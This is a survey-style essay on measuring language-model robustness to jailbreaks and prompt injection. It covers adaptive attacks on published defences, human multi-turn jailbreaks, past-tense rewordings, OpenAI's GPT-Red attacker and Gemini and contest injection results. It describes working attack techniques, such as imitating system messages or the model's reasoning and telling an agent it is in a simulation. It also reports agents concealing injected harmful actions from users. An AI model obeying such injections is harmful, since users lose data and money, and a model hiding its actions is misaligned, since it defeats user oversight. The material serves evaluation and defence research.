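Image researchers had the same problem years earlier. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, a kind of gradient masking that makes the gradient useless to an attacker but leaves the harmful inputs in place. For example, if a defence rounds every pixel value, the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gradient ascent doesn't move. This increases the search error without lowering the worst-case loss. Athalye and colleagues developed attacks that overcame each type of masking they found.

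### Adaptive attacks on twelve defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences for language models. Three change the prompt, four filter the model's inputs or outputs, two depend on a secret that the attacker supposedly doesn't know, and three (StruQ, Meta-SecAlign and circuit breakers) train the model.

For each defence, the researchers chose the attacks they thought most likely to work:

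- They used GCG only against RPO, a protective prompt, where it succeeded 96% of the time.
- Their reinforcement-learning attacker received the methods section of the defence's paper. It had 32 sessions per case, with five attempts in each, and saw the model's reply and a score after every attempt.
- Their genetic search sent up to 800 queries per case.
- More than 500 people took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes.

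Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. The reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded on 100% of HarmBench requests against circuit breakers and in every case tested against StruQ, usually by imitating a system message. Genetic search succeeded 96% of the time against Meta-SecAlign on the agent benchmark AgentDojo, where its developers had reported a 2% success rate for static attacks. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand, so a faulty judge does not explain these results.

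With StruQ and Meta-SecAlign, the attacker controlled the same part of the input as in training but found much stronger text to put there, so the failures were due to search error. Nasr and colleagues conclude that training on fixed or weak attacks does not generalise. They add that, for images, only searching for attacks inside the training loop has given meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack included in the search. Their results are therefore strong evidence against training on stored attacks but weak evidence about methods such as MixAT and SecPO, which search against the current model. In the SecPO experiments, adding such a search to Meta-SecAlign's training made the model much harder to attack.

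### People compared with genetic search

Nasr and colleagues compared the human competitors with the genetic search on 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one person succeeded on every combination, so each was known to have a working injection. The search succeeded on 69% of the combinations and failed to find a working injection in the other nine.

The comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them tried each case, while the search ran only once. Chouldechova and colleagues liken such mismatches to comparing three-year survival under one medical treatment with two-year survival under another. Individual people's results were closer to the search's. Of the three people who attempted all 29 cases, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

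### Conversations over several turns

Human testers had already exposed weaknesses in trained models a year earlier. For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) hired experienced testers to attack four defended versions of Llama-3-8B through a chat window. Each tester had up to 30 minutes per request, and up to three could try the same request independently. An attack counted as successful only if both a human reviewer and GPT-4o confirmed it. The study covered only defences that do not train against one particular attack, which excluded R2D2.

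The table shows success rates on 240 HarmBench requests. DERTA trains a model to refuse even after it has started a harmful reply. CYGNET is a closed model that uses circuit breakers. Its developers produced its automated result with a different set of attacks.

| Defence | Any of six automated attacks | People | Average time per successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 8.3% | 51.7% | 13.9 minutes |
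| Latent adversarial training | 10.0% | 75.4% | 17.3 minutes |
| DERTA | 68.3% | 87.9% | 12.6 minutes |
| CYGNET | 0% | 70.4% | 16.5 minutes |

Latent training looked about as strong as circuit breakers against automated attacks but was much weaker against human attackers. About 92% of the successful attacks took more than one turn. Some testers defeated circuit breakers by giving new names to the words that triggered the defence.

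Li and colleagues suggest that developers had trained mostly on short, single-turn exchanges, which would make this a coverage error. But they did not test people limited to one message, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of longer conversations from that of human skill. The reinforcement-learning attacker later succeeded every time against circuit breakers by optimising single prompts. This suggests that conversation was not essential, and part of the gap in 2024 was probably search error in the automated attacks.

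### A stronger embedding attack on circuit breakers

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tested their defence against both text and embedding attacks. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) repeated the embedding attack with three changes. They replaced the optimiser with one that uses only the sign of the gradient, which made the attack less sensitive to step size. They started from the embeddings of a meaningful sentence instead of a row of "x" tokens. They also generated a reply every five steps, up to 20 per request, and counted the attack as successful if any reply was harmful.

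The original attack succeeded on 15.7% of requests with Mistral-7B and 9.6% with Llama-3-8B. The new optimiser and starting point raised these rates to 57.2% and 51.7%, and the extra replies raised both to 100%. The researchers did not tune any settings. The new optimiser and starting point exposed search error within the embedding space. The extra replies also gave the attacker more chances to succeed and the judge more chances to make a mistake, but a manual check of 20 replies per model found only one false alarm.

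Because of the relaxation gap, these results don't show that text attacks would succeed equally often. Schwinn and Geisler call the attack unrealistically strong for closed models, whose users cannot supply embeddings, and recommend it as a sanity check. If a developer reports high robustness to unlimited embedding changes, the attack was probably too weak. According to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), later attacks also bypassed defences that monitor hidden activations by searching for a harmful reply and harmless-looking activations at the same time.

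### Requests in the past tense

Some failures can be found with almost no search. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about how people did such things in the past. Each request was tried 20 times and counted as a success if any attempt worked. The table gives success rates according to two judges.

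| Model | Direct request, GPT-4 judge | Past tense, GPT-4 judge | Past tense, Llama-3 judge | Future tense, GPT-4 judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 56% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 65% | 61% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 25% | 5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 27% | 9% | 11% |

Repetition explains only part of the increase, since a single past-tense attempt succeeded on 57% of requests to GPT-4o. With GPT-4 as the judge, the attack succeeded most often against R2D2, the only model in the test with adversarial training against GCG. Future-tense requests worked almost as often on R2D2, which fits the earlier finding that it had learned to refuse commands instead of harmful content.

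This is a coverage error, and developers can correct it with more training data if they already know the rewording. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on refusals to past-tense versions of 50 requests and tested it on 50 others. When refusals made up 5% of the data, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to 0%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 3% to 22%. With 2% refusals, the figures were 24% and 6%. The researchers did not test whether the model became more resistant to other rewordings. Two years later, prompts from a diffusion model exposed the same type of error in models trained with embedding attacks.

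### Whether tampering predicts text attacks

Testers cannot try text attacks that nobody has invented, so Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) investigated whether attacks on a model's internals could substitute for them in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used 65 versions of Llama-3-8B, nearly all of them checkpoints from eight methods for making a model forget hazardous biology. They measured an attack's success by how much it restored the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

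The researchers compared five text attacks with six kinds of tampering: shifting embeddings, shifting hidden activations, deleting weights, and three forms of fine-tuning. Models more vulnerable to shifts in embeddings or hidden activations also tended to be more vulnerable to the best text attack. Adding tampering results to text results improved predictions of the worst text attack, raising the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83 with four predictors. Correlations were weaker for a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute, though vulnerability to weight deletion and to fine-tuning on harmless text still predicted its success.

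Fine-tuning on relevant data gave a better cautious estimate of how well text attacks can do. The stronger of two such fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best text attack on 64 of the 65 models, and matched or beat the Institute's attack on 60. But the estimate can be much too high. For the version of Llama that used circuit breakers to suppress the knowledge, the best text attack raised accuracy from 26% to 28%, where guessing gives 25%, while the best tampering attack raised it to 66%. A developer of a closed model would learn from this that the knowledge is still in the weights, but not whether a user could extract it.

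The estimate is also not a guarantee, because a better text attack than the ones tested might exist. All the models came from one base model, and checkpoints from the same training run are not independent evidence. In a smaller test on nine models trained to refuse harmful requests, fine-tuning again tended to beat text attacks, but Che and colleagues found no reliable correlation in general between the success of tampering attacks and that of text attacks.

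A correlation between latent and text attacks also doesn't show that training on latent attacks protects against text attacks. In Che and colleagues' comparison of unlearning methods, accuracy after the best text attack was 34% for a method called RMU and 39% for RMU with latent adversarial training, so adding the latent attacks did not help here. *TamperBench* (2026) has since collected tampering attacks and defences in one toolkit, which should make it easier to repeat such comparisons on other models.

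### Unreliable judges

The two judges in the past-tense experiment gave very different success rates. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a larger study of such disagreements. Of 6,642 human labels for replies that one automatic judge had flagged as harmful, only 1,437 (22%) agreed with the judge. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four other judges did little better than chance.

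The sample makes judges look less accurate than they would be on all replies, because it leaves out plain refusals, which judges can easily recognise. But it does represent the replies that determine a reported success rate. False alarms accumulate over repeated attempts, so they inflated the success rate of Best-of-N most. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate before correction and the lowest afterwards. Hughes and colleagues' figures for Best-of-N are more trustworthy because they rest on manual review. In the study, people did not rate replies as consistently more harmful as attacks continued to optimise, which suggests that the attacks were optimising a flawed objective.

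The researchers recommend multiplying the success rate by the judge's precision (the share of flagged replies that are actually harmful). They also recommend collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first. Their labels do not cover replies from adversarially trained models or models with circuit breakers, which might be even harder to judge because they are unusual.

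Judges can also miss harmful replies. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, found that a specialised classifier caught 97% of harmful replies, with a precision of 84%. Three general chat models used as judges had a precision of 81% to 94% but caught only 6% to 65% of harmful replies. If half of a model's replies were harmful and these rates applied, the classifier would give an attack success rate of 58%, and the least sensitive chat model would give about 3% or 4%. A developer who used that chat model could mistake a very vulnerable model for a robust one.

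### What a small test set can establish

Even a perfect judge cannot make a small test conclusive. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a result with no failures should change someone's beliefs. Suppose a model's failure rate is either p or half of p. After n independent tests without a failure, the odds in favour of the higher rate are multiplied by

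[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

With 520 tests, the factor is 0.07 when p = 1%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate, and 0.77 when p = 0.1%, which is almost no evidence. Many of the training experiments used only 40 requests. With 40 tests and no failures, the factor is 0.12 when p = 10% and 0.82 when p = 1%, so 40 tests can rule out common failures but not uncommon ones.

A better attack can provide more evidence than a larger test set, but a high success rate alone does not make an attack informative. In Kaur's example, an attack breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptably safe ones. If it fails once, the odds that the model is safe rise by a factor of nine. If it instead breaks 90% of both kinds, a failure provides no evidence. Schwinn and Geisler's embedding attack also could not show which models were safer against text attacks, because it succeeded on every request to the circuit-breaker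 models and to three models without circuit breakers.

### Attackers with limited resources

Outside researchers usually give the attacker more resources than many real attackers have. Nasr and colleagues say they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. A defence that fails this test can still stop careless attackers and slow down others. Nasr and colleagues see some practical value even in the filters they defeated, for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

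Their own data show a modest increase in the effort an attack requires. Genetic search broke the original Llama-3.3-70B in 100% of cases, with a median of 14 queries. It broke Meta-SecAlign, a model trained from Llama-3.3-70B, in 96% of cases, with a median of 37. If the provider had a 5% chance of noticing each query and closing the account, an attacker would have a 49% chance of completing 14 queries but only a 15% chance of completing 37. Adding a filter called PIGuard to Meta-SecAlign reduced the search's success rate to 64% and raised the median to 93 queries, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the system completed from 73% to 38%.

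Such delays matter most when an attacker must succeed repeatedly, as in a large fraud campaign, or must experiment on a monitored system. They matter much less when one dangerous answer is enough, or when the attacker can practise privately on an open model. The testers hired by Li and colleagues averaged 17 minutes per successful attack on the model with latent training, which would hardly discourage someone who wanted a single answer.

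## Evidence from deployed models

Companies that sell AI models can search for failures on a far larger scale than research experiments. AdvGame's training runs took up to 768 GPU-hours. For GPT-5.6 alone, OpenAI reports using more than 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU-hours to look for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests. Outsiders also compete for prizes by finding failures in commercial models.

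### How GPT-Red tests its attacks

OpenAI trained GPT-Red starting from GPT-5.5, using about as much compute as was used for the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model. GPT-Red's main tool lets it test an attack before submitting it. GPT-Red writes the attack to a file. The tool inserts the text at a fixed place in the defender's input, such as one search result, runs the defender, and returns a record of the defender's actions, often with token probabilities and comments from judging models. GPT-Red can edit the file and try again, or write a program that tests many variants at once.

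To measure what the tool contributes, OpenAI gave it to a language model that had not been trained as an attacker. With the same number of queries, refining an attack step by step broke more test cases than best-of-N sampling, in which the same model made independent attempts. The advantage was largest when the attacker could make many queries.

### Self-play against several defenders

GPT-Red and its defenders learn together. Each round of training works as follows:

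1. The algorithm picks a task, a defender, a place for the attack and a goal, such as sending a secret key to an outside website.
2. GPT-Red queries the defender and submits one final attack.
3. Programs and language models check whether the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns nothing.
4. The defender carries on with its task with the attack in place, and both models learn from their rewards.

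The validity checks restrict the search to the perturbation set. GPT-Red can change only one tool response or a few unprivileged files, and some tasks also limit the attack's length or require a particular data format. In jailbreak tasks, the checks reject prompts that already contain the harmful content and ask only for a translation, since the user would learn nothing new from the reply.

In prompt-injection tasks that involve tools, GPT-Red earns a reward only for a valid success. The defender must also finish the user's task, so it can't succeed by ignoring all outside data. For jailbreaks, a judge gives GPT-Red partial credit based on how close the reply comes to the most harmful possible answer.

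In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, probably because a reward for success alone doesn't encourage variety. A single approach works less well against several defenders with different strengths, so the attacker learns to find each one's weaknesses. After a run against nine fixed defenders, OpenAI tried the attacks found on each defender against the other eight, and they did not always work. This suggests that the attacker had tailored its attacks to each defender, but OpenAI gives no numbers for the single-defender runs.

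In a smaller experiment, OpenAI compared self-play with training against fixed attackers. Self-play produced the most robust defender, even when a fixed attacker had the query tool. However, most of the test attacks came from OpenAI's own trained attackers, and this may have favoured defenders trained in the same way. In AdvGame, by contrast, training the attacker mattered less than other design choices.

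### GPT-Red compared with people

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on scenarios from a public contest that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people. An untrained GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it had to write a single attack without testing it, and much better when it could use the query tool.

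The comparison doesn't show what people could achieve with equal effort, because the contest included GPT-5.1 only in its second wave and participants chose which scenarios to attack. OpenAI also points out that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red does not try.

GPT-Red also successfully attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, it made the live agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

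### Results for GPT-5.6

OpenAI then used GPT-Red to write injections for GPT-5.6's training. OpenAI's descriptions suggest that GPT-Red had finished learning by then, but leave unclear whether it wrote its attacks against GPT-5.6 as that model changed during training. Earlier versions of GPT-Red had supplied training attacks since GPT-5.2 (GPT-5.3 according to the announcement), so comparing GPT-5.6 with the models just before it does not isolate the effect of training on GPT-Red's attacks.

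In one test, GPT-Red wrote new attacks against each model in the contest's scenarios. The average success rate per attempt fell with each release and was below 4% for GPT-5.6, even without system-level defences such as filters. OpenAI describes the 84% for GPT-5.1 as a share of scenarios, not attempts, so comparing the two figures may not show how much the models improved. Even at a 4% success rate, an attacker making ten independent attempts would have a 34% chance of succeeding at least once.

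GPT-Red supplied both the training attacks and this test, so GPT-5.6 may have learned to resist the kinds of injection GPT-Red produces more than injections in general. OpenAI's tests on withheld material address part of this problem. For one of them, OpenAI took a set of GPT-Red's attacks, trained on the half that worked less often and tested on the other half. It also withheld one dataset from each area, such as web search, and all tasks in which an agent writes code. GPT-5.6's defence rate across these tests ranged from just above 50% to 89%, though some of the failures may be errors in labelling or grading. Withholding tasks also tests whether resistance extends to new tasks, rather than to a new attacker.

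GPT-5.6 resisted all the recorded human attacks from the contest. One appeared to succeed, but that was a grading error. People had written those attacks for older models, so someone attacking GPT-5.6 directly might find others that work.

Averages over many attacks can also hide a weak spot. According to OpenAI's announcement, GPT-5.6 failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, in which the attack arrives in a chat message. It failed about 80 times as often, on 4.1% of attacks, against a version of the attacker that specialised in imitating the defender's private reasoning. That was still far below GPT-5.1's failure rate of 94.8%.

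Progress on jailbreaks was less clear. GPT-Red had less training on them and on multi-turn attacks. An August 2026 update, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), reports that adaptive multi-turn jailbreaks worked about as well on the new ChatGPT versions of GPT-5.6 as on recent predecessors. The test used the lowest reasoning setting and left out some production safeguards, and OpenAI regards the results as provisional.

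### Static and adaptive attacks on Gemini

Google DeepMind had already compared recorded attacks with new ones on an adversarially trained model. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, studied attackers who hide text in an email or calendar entry to make Gemini reveal private information, such as a passport number. The same text had to work in many conversations that the attacker had not seen.

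The researchers used three search methods. Their version of TAP scored each reply by how closely it resembled the command the attacker wanted, because recording only success or failure gave too little guidance. The actor-critic attack used one language model to propose texts and another to suggest improvements, guided by the target's probabilities. Beam search added random tokens and kept those that made the harmful command more probable.

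To train Gemini 2.5, Google DeepMind gave another model successful attacks from these searches as examples, and that model wrote thousands more. Google DeepMind obtained safe replies by adding a warning to the prompt, and kept only those that carried out the user's request and ignored the attack. It then combined fine-tuning on these replies with reinforcement learning. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

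In a fixed set of 1,799 prompts, attacks optimised against Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5. The researchers also ran new searches against each model, and the table gives the success rate of the best text each search found for stealing a passport number.

| Search | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
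|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues conclude that the fixed test alone would have made Gemini 2.5 look more robust than it was. The difference between 18% and 94.6% reflects more than adaptation, however, because the fixed set involved other tools and many attacks, while the table reports only the best text from each search. The calendar results show search error more clearly, since beam search found no text that worked on Gemini 2.5, while TAP found one that worked in 94.6% of conversations.

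Recorded attacks sometimes work better than a new search. The researchers had earlier tested eight add-on defences for Gemini 2.0 with all three searches. In eight of the 24 combinations, reusing attacks found on the undefended model worked better than searching against the defended one. The researchers suspect that the defences gave the search poor feedback without removing the vulnerability, much as gradient masking does in image models. Testing with both kinds of attack helps avoid overestimating such defences.

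The comparison between the two Gemini versions also mixes the effect of adversarial training with that of other changes. Shi and colleagues think Gemini 2.5's greater capability probably made it easier to attack in ordinary language, which would hide some of the benefit of training. Adding a warning against revealing private information to the end of the prompt made a much larger difference, reducing TAP's success in the calendar test from 94.6% to 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. With the same warning, TAP's success was 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, which lacked the adversarial training. But the warning may also stop the model from sharing information when the user wants it to.

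### The public injection contest

The security company Gray Swan ran the contest whose scenarios OpenAI later reused. Dziemian and colleagues report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models for a share of $40,000 in prizes. The models acted as agents that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier contest that collected 1.8 million attacks on 22 models. More than 60,000 of those attacks succeeded.

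In the newer contest, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers could keep trying, so even the lower rate gave them many successes. At least one attack worked on Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scored scenarios, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. For every model, the number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so attackers had not run out of working attacks when the contest ended. But a slightly edited copy of a successful attack counted as a new success, so this growth doesn't show that attackers kept finding new weaknesses.

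Dziemian and colleagues also took a selection of 2,679 successful attacks and tried them on models other than the ones they had broken. Attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models, but none of those that had broken Qwen3 VL, a more vulnerable model, worked on Opus 4.5. Attacks saved from a vulnerable model may therefore be poor training data for a more robust one, which fits SecPO's results with saved injections.

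Of the 27 strategies that people used in the contest, the most successful was imitating the model's own reasoning, an approach that an early version of GPT-Red had also discovered. One template, which told the agent that it was inside a simulation, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes. These results suggest that many models share weaknesses that a developer could train against directly.

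Dziemian and colleagues call their success rates an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because participants could see the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. Real attackers usually know less. But the rates are not an upper bound on the worst case, because a better search could find more successful attacks, as GPT-Red did against GPT-5.1. The organisers also asked companies to switch off their filters, and most models ran without extended reasoning, so the results could have been different with those features on.

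### System-card results in 2026

Developers publish safety results for each new model in a report called a system card. The table gives injection results from system cards and from a test of Gemini 3 Pro by Dziemian and colleagues. The rows differ in the attacks used and the number of attempts, so they can't be used to rank the companies.

| Model | Attacks | Success counted over | Safeguards | Attack success |
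|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, February 2026 card | Anthropic's test | 1 attempt | Off | 17.8% |
| Claude, February 2026 card | Anthropic's test | 200 attempts | Off | 78.6% |
| Claude, February 2026 card | Anthropic's test | 200 attempts | On | 57.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 card | GPT-Red | Average per query | Not stated | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 card | 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's contests | 15 attempts | On | 8.5% |
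| Gemini 3 Pro | 2,679 attacks from the contest above | 1 attempt | Not tested | 16% |

VentureBeat reports the Claude figures from Anthropic's card. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the cumulative success rate would have reached 79% after only eight attempts, so some cases must have been much harder to break than others. The safeguards reduced the success rate, but an attacker with 200 attempts still succeeded more than half the time.

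OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests against the company's own attacker, GPT-Red, and against attacks from Gray Swan. The defence rate against GPT-Red rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. Gray Swan's attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% of the time against Astra. The number of attempts explains part of the difference between Astra's two results, since at least one of 15 independent attempts with a 0.21% success rate would succeed about 3% of the time. Gray Swan's attacks are useful because they do not come from OpenAI's own attacker, but they are static.

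OpenAI also tested Astra against jailbreak attackers that it had not used in training. These attackers could adapt over several turns, and Astra resisted them better than earlier models did. This is better evidence that Astra's robustness extends beyond the training attackers, although OpenAI chose the test attackers too.

Dziemian and colleagues' recorded attacks succeeded 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro and 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison favours the newer model, because the set included attacks that had already worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and none designed for Gemini 3 Pro.

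Fixed tests can also become too easy to be informative. In its August update, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 100% of a set of known injections in connected apps. Earlier models had already scored at least 99.8%, and OpenAI had stopped using the test by the time it released Astra.

### Attacks that go untried or unnoticed

Public contests and commercial testing offer advantages over small experiments, including hundreds of thousands of attempts, realistic tools and people paid to find unexpected approaches. But the results cover only attacks that somebody tried. In the main contest, for instance, participants could not plan an attack over several turns, so its success rates don't measure how well such attacks work.

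Successful attacks may also go unnoticed in ordinary use. When Opus 4.5 carried out the harmful action in the contest, its final reply also met the other requirements, including concealment, about 24% of the time. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figure was about 53%. Participants were trying to hide their attacks, as real attackers often would, and a user might have to read a long record of the agent's actions to discover a hidden attack. A low number of reported incidents is therefore weak evidence that few attacks succeed.

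OpenAI reproduces jailbreaks that people report, adds protections and tests again. This can fix failures that its own search missed, but only after someone has noticed and reported them.
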